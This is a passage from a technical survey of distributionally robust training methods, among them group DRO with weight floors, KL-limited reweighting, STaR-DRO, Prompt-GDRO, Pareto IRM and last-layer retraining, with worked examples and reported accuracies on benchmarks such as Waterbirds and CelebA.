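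Clipping adds a further error. Suppose the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next. The average excess loss is zero, but clipping sets the negative value to zero and raises the average to 0.25. A domain where two equally good models often disagree will therefore seem to have room for improvement. Such disagreement is probably most common in unpredictable text, so clipping brings back some of the sensitivity to noise that excess loss was supposed to remove.

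The weights also depend on the choice of reference model. Xie and colleagues ran DoReMi on another dataset, GLaM, then ran it again with a new reference model trained on the first run's proportions. The share of conversations rose from 10% to 22%, and the share of forum posts fell from 16% to 4%. The lowest attainable loss on a domain can't depend on the mixture the developer started from, so the loss of at least one of the two reference models was a poor estimate of it. The second set of weights was clearly better, and matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

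Training a separate reference model for each domain would follow the theory more closely and would be practical for small models. Until someone shows that this gives stable weights, equal proportions or UniMax are safer starting points, and a developer who uses DoReMi should compare the final model on each domain with one trained on the original mixture.

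## Guaranteeing the original distribution a minimum share

Group DRO and minimax regret can both leave the original distribution with a weight of zero. To prevent this, a developer can either set a minimum weight for the original or penalize weights that move far from chosen starting values. Both methods reduce protection for the worst environment.

### A floor under the weight

Suppose the original distribution is environment 1 and must keep at least a share s of the weight:

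minimize over θ: max Σₑ qₑRₑ(θ), subject to Σₑ qₑ = 1, qₑ ≥ 0 and q₁ ≥ s

Set the guaranteed share aside and write the remaining weight as (1 − s)rₑ, where the rₑ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The weighted sum is then s · R₁ + (1 − s) Σₑ rₑRₑ. The maximum puts all of r on the worst environment, so the objective becomes

minimize over θ: s · R₁(θ) + (1 − s) · maxₑ Rₑ(θ)

At s = 0 this is group DRO, and at s = 1 it is ordinary training on the original data.

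When the original distribution is a mixture of groups, the floor applies to each group's natural share, so that q_g ≥ s · p_g. The same steps give s times the average risk in natural proportions plus (1 − s) times the worst group's risk. For Waterbirds with s = 0.5, landbirds on land keep at least 36.5% of the weight, whereas group DRO can reduce their weight to zero. A developer could implement this by drawing half of each batch from the dataset as it is and weighting the other half as group DRO does.

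Minimax REx with a positive λ_min also guarantees every environment the same minimum weight. DoReMi's smoothing does this for domains, but with c = 0.001 and 22 domains, the minimum is only 0.0045% of the total weight.

The cost to the worst environment has a simple bound. Let θ₀ minimize the worst risk W, and let θₛ minimize the objective with the floor. Since θₛ does at least as well as θ₀ on its own objective,

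W(θₛ) − W(θ₀) ≤ s/(1 − s) · [R₁(θ₀) − R₁(θₛ)]

With s = 0.25, the risk on the worst environment rises by at most a third as much as the risk on the original distribution falls. With s = 0.5, it rises by at most the same amount. A developer can therefore choose s by deciding how much extra loss on the worst environment to accept for a given improvement on the original distribution. The bound assumes that training finds the true minimum, which it may not do for a neural network.

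A floor guarantees weight, not accuracy. If the network fits all its training data, the weight again has little effect.

### Limiting how far the weights move

The second kind of limit starts from a set of prior weights pₑ and subtracts a penalty for leaving them:

minimize over θ: max over q of Σₑ qₑRₑ(θ) − τ · KL(q ‖ p)

Here KL(q ‖ p) is Σₑ qₑ ln(qₑ/pₑ), which is zero when q = p. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, derive the best weights for the examples inside one environment, and the same steps work for whole environments. Add a multiplier μ for the condition that the weights sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to qₑ to zero:

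Rₑ − τ · (ln(qₑ/pₑ) + 1) + μ = 0

The optimal qₑ is proportional to pₑ · exp(Rₑ/τ). Substituting these weights back gives the objective τ · ln Σₑ pₑ exp(Rₑ/τ), a smooth version of the maximum. A large τ keeps the weights near the prior, and as τ approaches zero the method becomes group DRO.

In the four-environment example, the exponentials at τ = 1 are 1.11, 1.65, 2.46 and 3.67. With a uniform prior, the original distribution's weight is 1.11/8.88, or 12.4%. With a prior of one half for the original and one sixth for each of the others, the weight is 0.553/1.849, or 29.9%.

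| Limit on the weights | Original (0.1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (group DRO) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Floor of 25% for the original | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| KL, τ = 1, uniform prior | 12.4% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| KL, τ = 1, prior of one half | 29.9% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 33.1% |
| KL, τ = 0.2, prior of one half | 0.6% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.1% |

With a uniform prior and τ = 1, the KL-limited weights equal those of the group DRO algorithm after 100 updates with γ = 0.01 and fixed risks. With further updates, group DRO's weights keep moving toward the worst environment, while the KL-limited weights change only when the risks change.

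The last row shows that the original distribution's weight can fall below its prior, even when the prior is large. The weight is at least p₁ · exp(−(R_max − R₁)/τ), where R_max is the largest risk, so it can become very small when τ is small or another environment is very hard. An environment with noisy labels would still gain weight, though using excess risks in the formula would help. With the invented excess risks from the previous section, τ = 1 and a prior of one half, the original would have 51% of the weight.

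The smooth maximum is at most the true maximum and falls short of it by no more than τ · ln(1/p), where p is the worst environment's prior. The KL-limited solution's worst risk can therefore exceed group DRO's by at most τ · ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest prior. At τ = 1 this bound is 1.39 for the uniform prior and 1.79 for the prior of one half, which is too loose to guarantee much. At τ = 0.1 it is about 0.14 and 0.18.

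Actual losses can be much smaller than these bounds. Agarwal and Zhang give an example that uses one number to estimate both a constant of 0.1 and a coin flip. It is simple enough to solve exactly, with the constant as the original distribution.

| Limit on the weights | Estimate | Risk, constant | Risk, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (group DRO) | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Floor of 25% | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.260 |
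| Floor of 50% | 0.300 | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| KL, τ = 0.2, equal priors | 0.385 | 0.081 | 0.263 |
| KL, τ = 1, equal priors | 0.323 | 0.050 | 0.281 |
| KL, τ = 1, prior of 75% | 0.225 | 0.016 | 0.326 |

A floor of 25% lowers the risk on the constant by 0.07 and raises the risk on the coin flip by only 0.01. The first few percentage points of weight add little risk on the coin flip because group DRO's solution is at the bottom of the coin flip's loss curve, where small moves barely change the loss. Each further reduction in the constant's risk raises the coin flip's risk by more.

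### KL-limited weights in continued pretraining

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study the same kind of objective, with equal prior weights and either KL or another divergence as the penalty. Their theory covers a single artificial neuron with arbitrary errors in the labels. They prove that their algorithm gets within a constant factor of the best attainable result under the worst weighting of the groups. The penalty also speeds up training, in that the bound on the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε instead of in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept.

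The algorithm extrapolates the weights before each model update. If the step sizes are about equal, it adds the latest change in the weights a second time. An environment whose weight fell from 0.10 to 0.04 would then have a weight of −0.02 in the next update. Cao and colleagues note that the extrapolated weights can be negative and handle this in their proof. A developer who uses the method to protect the original distribution should check the extrapolated weights too.

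Cao and colleagues also tried the update on Sheared-LLaMA, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that other researchers had made by pruning a larger model. They continued its pretraining on RedPajama, a large text dataset. The baseline already used an exponential rule to change the mix of sources during training, and they replaced only that rule.

The paper calls the results promising but describes the experiment as a preliminary exploration. It reports unweighted average accuracy on 11 downstream tasks, which doesn't show how well the model predicts RedPajama text in its original proportions. The new rule also introduces the KL limit and the extrapolation at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Setting the prior to the dataset's natural proportions instead of equal weights would test more directly whether the rule protects the original mixture.

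### Bounded multipliers in STaR-DRO

In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) did measure performance on the original distribution. They fine-tuned language models to label secure messages between patients and clinicians at Yale New Haven Health. For each sentence, the model chooses among nine codes for what the writer is doing, such as giving information or sharing a decision, then chooses a more specific subcode and quotes the supporting words. They trained on 448 messages and tested on 752 from the same source. Two codes account for more than 65% of all labels.

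The nine codes serve as groups. STaR-DRO changes group DRO in several steps:

1. It keeps a moving average of each group's loss, so that a single batch has less influence.
2. It divides these averages by their mean over the groups in the batch, which leaves only their relative difficulty.
3. It updates the adversarial weights with a rule that can set a group's weight to exactly zero.
4. It converts each weight q into a multiplier between 1 and a ceiling U.

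With G groups, the conversion is

multiplier = 1 + (U − 1) · [(Gq − 1)/(G − 1)]^0.75

A group with a weight of 1/G or less gets a multiplier of 1. With nine groups and U = 10, a group that has half the adversarial weight gets a multiplier of about 5.8. Fodeh and colleagues set U between 10 and 30.

They describe this as emphasizing hard groups without suppressing easier ones, which isn't quite accurate. The loss function divides by the sum of the multipliers, so an easy group's share of the training signal still falls when another group's multiplier rises. But no group's share can fall to zero, because the multipliers are capped at U. With four equally large environments, U = 10 and all the adversarial weight on the hardest one, the original distribution would keep 1/13 of the training signal, or 7.7%. With U = 30 it would keep 3%.

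The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the test messages. Both robust methods were active only in the last two of three epochs.

| Llama model | Code F1: fine-tuning | Standard DRO | STaR-DRO | Subcode F1: fine-tuning | Standard DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 | 63.21 | 61.86 | 64.45 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 | 64.90 | 63.55 | 66.03 |
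| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 | 66.52 | 64.31 | 66.80 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 | 67.78 | 68.68 | 69.30 |

These scores pool all the test messages, so common codes count the most. Standard DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three smaller models, by an average of 1.9 points on codes and 1.6 on subcodes. STaR-DRO did better than fine-tuning in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the smallest model's code score fell by 0.08 points, although Fodeh and colleagues write that both scores improved at every size.

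Noise in the weight updates is a more plausible cause of standard DRO's lower code F1 than too little weight on common messages. The default batch had three examples per device, so most of the nine groups were usually missing from it, and standard DRO updated its weights from only the groups present. The validation losses don't fit the other explanation well. In the model with 3 billion parameters, standard DRO lowered the average loss on the frequent groups from 0.358 to 0.332, even though code F1 fell by 2.1 points. The frequent groups also had a higher loss than the rare ones under ordinary fine-tuning, so this dataset doesn't have an easy majority that worst-case training would neglect.

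An ablation on the same model gives better evidence for limiting the weights. Without the bounded multipliers, STaR-DRO's code F1 went from 1.1 above fine-tuning to 0.6 below it, and the loss on frequent groups rose from 0.309 to 0.346. Removing the moving average or the rescaling lowered code F1 less, but either change eliminated most of the gain. The paper doesn't include a test of standard DRO with a simple floor, which would show whether the more elaborate steps are necessary.

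Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by about a third.

### Solved prompts and standard prompts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the easy part of the original distribution is the prompts the model already solves. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* introduces Prompt-GDRO, which shifts weight from these prompts to harder ones. It bins prompts by estimated pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. As the model improves, a prompt changes bins only after its estimate crosses the boundary by a set margin.

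The method keeps a moving average of each bin's mean loss and gives more weight to bins with a high average. Using the mean instead of the total prevents a bin from gaining weight just because it contains many prompts. The paper's theoretical analysis links a version with exponential weights to group DRO with an entropy limit, which is the same as the KL limit with a uniform prior.

Taking weight from solved prompts may do less harm here than in ordinary training. The baseline, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes four attempts at each prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If all four are correct, the rewards give no gradient, so the prompt's weight doesn't affect what the model learns from them. This happens 66% of the time for a prompt that the model gets right 90% of the time. The rewards also give no gradient when all four attempts are wrong,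 so prompts of intermediate difficulty are the most informative.

Pass@8 is a lenient measure of whether a model can solve a prompt. A model that answers a prompt correctly only 30% of the time still has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Prompt-GDRO can therefore classify a prompt as easy even though a user who asks once would usually get a wrong answer.

On a dataset of about 14,100 reasoning problems, Prompt-GDRO improved pass@8 over GRPO by a relative 9.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 13.1% for the 4-billion model and 9.0% for the 8-billion model. These figures come from mathematical reasoning benchmarks and don't measure whether accuracy fell on easy prompts or on the original mix of prompts. Rollout-GDRO, a separate method in the same paper, changes how many attempts each prompt gets while keeping the average fixed. Its gains were similar, at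 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. If the training loss averages over each prompt's attempts, extra attempts make the gradient less noisy without taking weight from easy prompts, so a developer concerned about the original mix might try this method first.

Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on both standard and reworded prompts, but their method, prompt-invariant reinforcement learning, doesn't reserve a share for the standard prompt. It draws one of five templates, perturbs the prompt's internal representation to make the task harder, and penalizes differences between the model's outputs for the perturbed and unperturbed prompts. The unperturbed prompt is therefore a reference point even when the training signal comes from a perturbed one.

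The method also changes the reward. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0 for everything else, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores the same as a wrong answer. The new reward is 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong answer in that format and −1 if the format is missing, plus a small bonus for an answer with the right meaning. Without separate scores for wrong answers and missing formats, a reworded prompt could seem hard only because the model had used the old format.

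The table shows average results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the three benchmarks that match the training data (a set of school exam questions and two sets of medical images).

| Training | Standard prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one template | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, five templates | 57.2% | 55.6% |
| Prompt-invariant training | 59.1% | 59.2% |

Adding templates to GRPO lowered accuracy on the original prompts by 1.6 points and, on these benchmarks, hardly improved accuracy on reworded ones. The new method removed the gap in accuracy between original and reworded prompts without lowering accuracy on the original ones. Tang and colleagues caution that their ablation doesn't show that either the new reward or the adversarial perturbation is necessary on its own. But the result is a counterexample to the idea that only a larger weight can protect the original distribution.

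### Adapting weights only inside each environment

Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting (ECTR), by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, sets a stricter limit by fixing the weight of each environment. Each of the E environments has a weight of 1/E on its prediction loss throughout training, and a second network shifts weight only among examples within the same environment. A KL penalty keeps the example weights from concentrating on a few examples.

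The original distribution then keeps its share, but training no longer weights its examples in their natural proportions. Suppose 95% of its examples have a loss of 0.1 and 5% have a loss of 2. With a KL strength of 1 and considering only these losses, the high-loss examples would rise from 5% to 26% of the original's weight. If the original is one of four environments, its low-loss examples would have about 18% of the total weight instead of 24%.

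ECTR also adds an invariance penalty like IRMv1's, but it uses the absolute value of the derivative instead of its square. The penalty uses the same example weights as the prediction loss. As with IRMv1, the penalty's gradient isn't a reweighting of the risks, so the fixed weights don't determine how much the original distribution influences the whole update.

In a synthetic experiment, one feature matched the label 80% of the time in every environment. In the hardest setting, a misleading feature matched the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 20% and 0.1% of the time in the two test environments. The test data were also noisier. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

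| Version of ECTR | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 68.4% | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Weights normalized over all environments | 64.1% | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| No KL limit | 63.0% | 68.4% | 72.2% |
| Penalty on unweighted risks | 60.5% | 65.0% | 70.3% |

The complete method scored 1.1 to 4.4 points higher than the version that normalized weights globally, which let weight move between environments. Fixing the weights between environments may not explain the gap. When Wang and colleagues kept the weighting inside environments and let the weights between them depend on size or risk, accuracy changed by at most about 0.1 points. The globally normalized version also used a different KL reference, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

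The KL penalty mattered when the second network learned quickly. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the effective sample size fell to about 0.1% of the number of examples and all five runs collapsed. With a strength of 10, the effective sample size stayed at 95% and no runs collapsed.

Giving hard examples more weight can also give mislabeled examples more weight. With 10% of the training labels corrupted on CelebA, two simpler rules that emphasize high-loss examples gave the mislabeled examples about twice their share of the training data, while ECTR gave them almost exactly their share. ECTR's worst-environment accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 44.5% and 46.2% for those rules. Uniform weights reached 50.3%, so ECTR improved on them only slightly, while the other two rules did worse.

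Most of the paper's results are for shifted data or the worst environment, so they don't show performance on the original distribution. An exception is NICO, an image dataset whose training and test images come from the same contexts. ECTR was more accurate there than other robust methods, reaching 85.7% on vehicles and 89.9% on animals, compared with 71.9% and 87.1% for group DRO and 65.5% and 76.1% for IRM. But these results don't show how far ECTR's accuracy was from that of ordinary training.

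### Keeping average loss as a separate objective

All the limits so far keep the weights on the environments' risks nonnegative, which can prevent a model from becoming invariant. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, so a classifier based on color has a lower weighted risk than one based on shape under any nonnegative weights, including those that guarantee the original distribution a minimum share.

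*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where even IRMv1 fails. A stable feature matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, and an unstable one matches it 89% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. The model that relies only on the stable feature satisfies IRMv1's condition, but so does a model that uses both features and performs better in both environments. The second model scores better under IRMv1 because its average loss is lower.

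The approach treats average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and V-REx's variance penalty as three separate objectives. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Adding V-REx's penalty makes the stable model Pareto optimal in this example, because its risk is the same in every training environment.

Minimizing a penalized sum can't find every Pareto-optimal model. Suppose three models have average losses of 0.2, 0.55 and 0.8, and penalties of 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2. The middle model is Pareto optimal, but no penalty strength selects it. If the weights on loss and penalty add up to 1, its weighted sum is always 0.55, while at least one of the other two has a sum of 0.5 or less.

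Chen and colleagues therefore train in two phases. In the *descent* phase, the model minimizes average loss alone. In the *balance* phase, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the average loss, the two penalties and their gradients.
2. Multiply each objective by a preference chosen in advance, and measure how far the three products are from being equal.
3. Solve a small linear program for nonnegative weights on the three gradients, which add up to 1, so that the combined step moves the products toward equality.
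4. Update the model with the weighted gradients.

Keeping average loss as a separate objective doesn't guarantee it much influence. Most experiments used preferences of 1 for average loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance of the risks. When the average loss is 0.5, multiplying each objective by its preference gives equal values for average loss and variance only if the variance is 5 × 10⁻¹³, a standard deviation of less than one millionth. The linear program fully rules out an increase only in the objective furthest from its target, which is almost always a penalty with these preferences.

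The method also does not guarantee the original distribution a positive weight. Suppose the solver gives the average loss a weight a and the variance a weight b. Ignoring the IRMv1 term, the effective weights are a times those of V-REx with β = b/a. In the four-environment example, the original distribution's weight is therefore negative when b is more than about 0.83a.

On the Colored MNIST test environment, the method reached 69.2%, compared with 68.6% for V-REx, 67.3% for IRMv1 and 65.8% for a tuned sum of all three terms. On a modified version based on the failure case, it reached 83.7% and V-REx reached 82.9%. The gains over V-REx are about as large as the variation between runs, but the gain over the tuned sum on the standard version is larger.

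They also tested it on six WILDS datasets, where it had the best average rank among nine methods.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Tuned sum | Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% | 64.9% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3% | 64.2% | 71.5% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| iWildCam, macro F1 on new cameras | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
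| RxRx1, new batches | 29.9% | 8.2% | 7.5% | 28.7% | 28.8% |

On RxRx1, the tuned sum recovered almost all the accuracy that IRMv1 and V-REx each lost when used separately, so little of that recovery can be attributed to the new optimizer. ERM still outperformed the Pareto method on iWildCam and RxRx1. All these scores are for new environments or the worst group, so they don't measure how much accuracy the method loses on the training environments.

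The paper's model-selection experiments give some idea of the trade-off. Chen and colleagues chose among trained models using the same balance between loss and penalties, instead of validation accuracy alone. On DomainBed's Colored MNIST, which holds out each environment in turn, IRMv1's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 24.2% in the environment where color is reversed. In the other two, it fell from 72.3% to 67.4% and from 72.6% to 64.8%. Most developers who expected the color to reverse would accept those losses. On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, the same rule raised IRMv1's worst score only from 35.6% to 37.0% and lowered its average over the locations from 44.9% to 41.1%.

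## Learning from the original data first and rebalancing only the last layer

Group DRO and its relatives change the weights while the whole network is still learning. A developer can instead let the network learn first and rebalance afterwards. The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so if the rest of the network turns an image x into a list of features h(x), the score for a class is

score(x) = a · h(x) + b

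In **last-layer retraining**, the developer first trains the whole network by ERM on the original distribution, then freezes h and refits a and b from scratch on held-out data, usually with the groups balanced. The original distribution therefore has a weight of 1 while the network learns features.

Rebalancing only the last layer relies on the premise that ERM already learns the stable features but weights them badly. Suppose a network extracts one number for the bird's shape and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer multiplies shape by 1 and background by 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the model classifies it as a landbird. Swapping the two multipliers corrects the error without changing the features.

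### When ERM learns the stable features

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ERM models on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested the models on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, gray background |
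|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three models recognized birds about equally well once the background was removed. Some of this ability may have come from their pretraining on ImageNet, a large photo collection. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in small networks trained from scratch on images that combined an easy digit with a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a linear classifier fitted to the frozen features could identify the harder picture if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that stable and misleading features seem to be separate in the last layer, which would explain why a linear layer can reweight them.

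The features learned from the original data are not always good enough for rebalancing the last layer to work. In the same digit experiments, they were not good enough when the harder cue was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit predicted the label perfectly. They were good enough when the digit predicted the wrong label in just 1% of the training images.

Noise is another cause of failure. *Freeze then Train* (2022) proves, in a simplified model, that last-layer retraining works when the stable feature is less noisy than the misleading one. If the stable feature is noisier, ERM learns it only weakly, and the new last layer has to scale it up, along with the unwanted signal mixed in with it. The error can then exceed the best attainable by a factor equal to the squared ratio of the noise levels, which is a factor of four when the stable feature is twice as noisy.

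### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced **deep feature reweighting (DFR)**. After ordinary training, they subsample the validation set so that its groups are equal in size, then fit a logistic regression to the frozen features. They repeat this with ten random subsets and average the results. For Waterbirds, each subset has only 133 images per group, or 532 overall, while the network produces 2,048 features. Because the features outnumber the images, they penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which drives the weights of irrelevant features to zero. The strength of this penalty is the only setting to tune.

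DFR needs group labels for the validation set, which in Waterbirds means 1,199 images. Group DRO needs them for the training images as well.

### Automatic feature reweighting

**Automatic feature reweighting (AFR)** needs no group labels to train the last layer. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training set and use its mistakes on the other 20% to find examples that probably belong to rare groups. Held-out example i gets the weight

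μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γp̂ⱼ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability the first model gave to the correct label yᵢ, and β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. At γ = 0 the weights only balance the classes. At γ = 4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one of the same class with p̂ = 0.95. The weights stay fixed while the last layer trains, and a penalty λ‖a − â‖² keeps the new parameters a close to the old ones â. The fixed weights and the penalty both preserve the original distribution's influence, because no example's weight can fall to zero and a large λ recovers the ERM model.

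On Waterbirds, setting γ = 4.4 gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the weight. On CelebA, no value of γ balanced the groups. The ERM model did worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, but blond women are about 14 times as numerous, so they got most of the extra weight. With balanced weights, the same procedure reached 86% worst-group accuracy instead of 82%.

Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to tune γ and λ and to decide when to stop training, but very few labels may be enough. On Waterbirds, five group-labeled validation images gave almost the full improvement, whereas DFR trained on those five images did worse than ERM.

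### Group-robust Sample Reweighting

**Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR)** uses group labels to choose weights for other, unlabeled examples. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, split the group-labeled validation set into a target set and a set for choosing the final model. The procedure is:

1. Train the network by ERM on 90% of the training set.
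2. Fit a new last layer to the other 10%, at first with equal weights.
3. Measure each group's loss on the target set, and shift weight toward the groups with high loss, as group DRO does.
4. Estimate how each held-out example's weight affects the target loss, and raise the weights of the examples that reduce it.
5. Refit the last layer and repeat, for 50 or 100 rounds.

The estimate in step 4 is an *influence function*:

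d(target loss)/dwᵢ = −∇(target loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on held-out example i, wᵢ is its weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. An example gains weight if training on it would move the last layer in a direction that helps the target groups, after allowing for how sharply the loss curves. The formula is exact for one linear layer with a penalty on large parameters, and H is then small enough to invert, whereas storing H for a network with a million parameters would take 4 terabytes.

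The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The averages again refer to the original distribution. The AFR figures come from Qiu and colleagues. The rest come from Qiao and colleagues, who took several from earlier papers.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
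| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 70.0 / 89.9 |
| DFR | Validation set, for training and tuning | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| AFR | Validation set, for tuning only | 90.4 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 73.4 / 81.4 | 68.7 / 89.8 |
| GSR | Validation set, for weighting and tuning | 92.9 / 94.9 | 87.0 / 90.9 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 71.7 / 85.9 |

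The gains over the ERM row are larger than they would be over a carefully tuned baseline. On CelebA, AFR's worst-group accuracy is only 2.3 points higher than that of the tuned ERM model in Idrissi et al.

GSR has the highest worst-group accuracy on both text datasets, although its weights don't balance the groups. When Qiao and colleagues mislabeled the class of up to 40% of the held-out examples, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the mislabeled examples from rare groups ended up with weights near zero.

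When the first stage included no examples from the rare groups, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell by 3.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.8 on MultiNLI, and GSR's fell by 5.1 and 4.3. Rare-group examples therefore help a network learn features, but it learns most of the useful features without them.

### What the second stage costs on the original distribution

Giving the original data full weight while learning features doesn't prevent lower accuracy on the original distribution. DFR lowers average accuracy by about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, 5 on CivilComments and less than 1 on MultiNLI. Since its features come from ordinary training on the whole training set, the drop must come from the new last layer. A developer who keeps the old last layer can easily reverse the drop by switching back to it.

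The loss in average accuracy can be much larger. Qiu and colleagues tested a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source helps to predict the diagnosis. ERM had 95.3% accuracy on average and 4.4% on the worst group, compared with 70.1% and 56.0% for AFR and 64.2% and 59.8% for DFR.

Some of the robustness can be gained with little loss of average accuracy on the original distribution, though. Qiao and colleagues also ran a simpler version of GSR that leaves out H. On Waterbirds it reached 87.5% on the worst group and 97.7% on average, which is 12.6 points above ERM on the worst group and 0.4 points below it on average. The full method added another 5.4 points on the worst group but lost another 2.8 on average. A developer who cares about both might well prefer the simpler version here.

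Another option is to keep original data in the second stage. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on a mix of original photographs and photographs with random backgrounds. The model relied less on backgrounds and kept most of its accuracy on the originals. They attribute the small remaining drop to backgrounds being informative in the original photographs, which would make the drop a consequence of invariance.

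### Why last-layer retraining works

In 2023, LaBonte and other researchers found that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training set. They called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues set out to explain this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025).

Their first hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples in a class toward the class average. The largest group dominates that average, so the last layer would suit that group. The features of held-out examples don't collapse this way. A last layer retrained on them by gradient descent might therefore approach the classifier with the widest margin, which under some conditions is also the best for the worst-performing group.

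To test this, they measured

NC₁ = (1/K) · tr(Σ_A Σ_R†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A describes how features vary within classes, Σ_R describes how the class averages differ, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure approaches zero as the classes collapse. Computing it exactly would have taken 144 to 425 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it from random vectors, which took less than 4 megabytes.

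The evidence went against the hypothesis at each step:

- NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It was also of similar size on training and held-out data.
- The retrained last layer was still far from the widest-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps.
- A group's smallest margin on the held-out data said little about its test accuracy. The correlations were about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

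Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that the held-out data had been better balanced than the training data. They varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's size, separately for each stage, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM models on the data held out for last-layer retraining.

Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and did worse when they were less balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of ERM trained at the same group ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments, but only 0.74 on CelebA and 0.80 on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, accuracy also fell as the groups approached equal size, which is consistent with GSR succeeding there with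 unequal weights.

With the datasets in their usual proportions and no balancing, last-layer retraining did no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. The earlier gains had come from two details of the experiments. On Waterbirds, the held-out data came from the validation set, where waterbirds on land make up 11% of the images, compared with 1% in the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline had been trained for a long time with class upsampling, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse. The same explanation fits AFR, whose weights shift the balance toward rare groups.

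They also compared subsampling, upsampling and upweighting in the second stage. The choice mattered little for balancing classes, as all three brought worst-group accuracy close to that of the best class-balanced ERM model, even if the first stage had used a poor method. On CelebA, upweighting the classes during full training gave a very poor model, but retraining its last layer repaired it, so the features were evidently still good despite the bad weighting.

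The choice mattered more when the aim was to balance groups. On CelebA, subsampling beat upsampling and upweighting whichever method the first stage had used. The likely reason is again overfitting to blond men. Half of the validation set contains only about 91 of them, and upsampling would draw each one about 47 times as often as each woman who isn't blond. Hill and colleagues also used no penalty on large parameters in the second stage, so upsampling and upweighting might do better with one.

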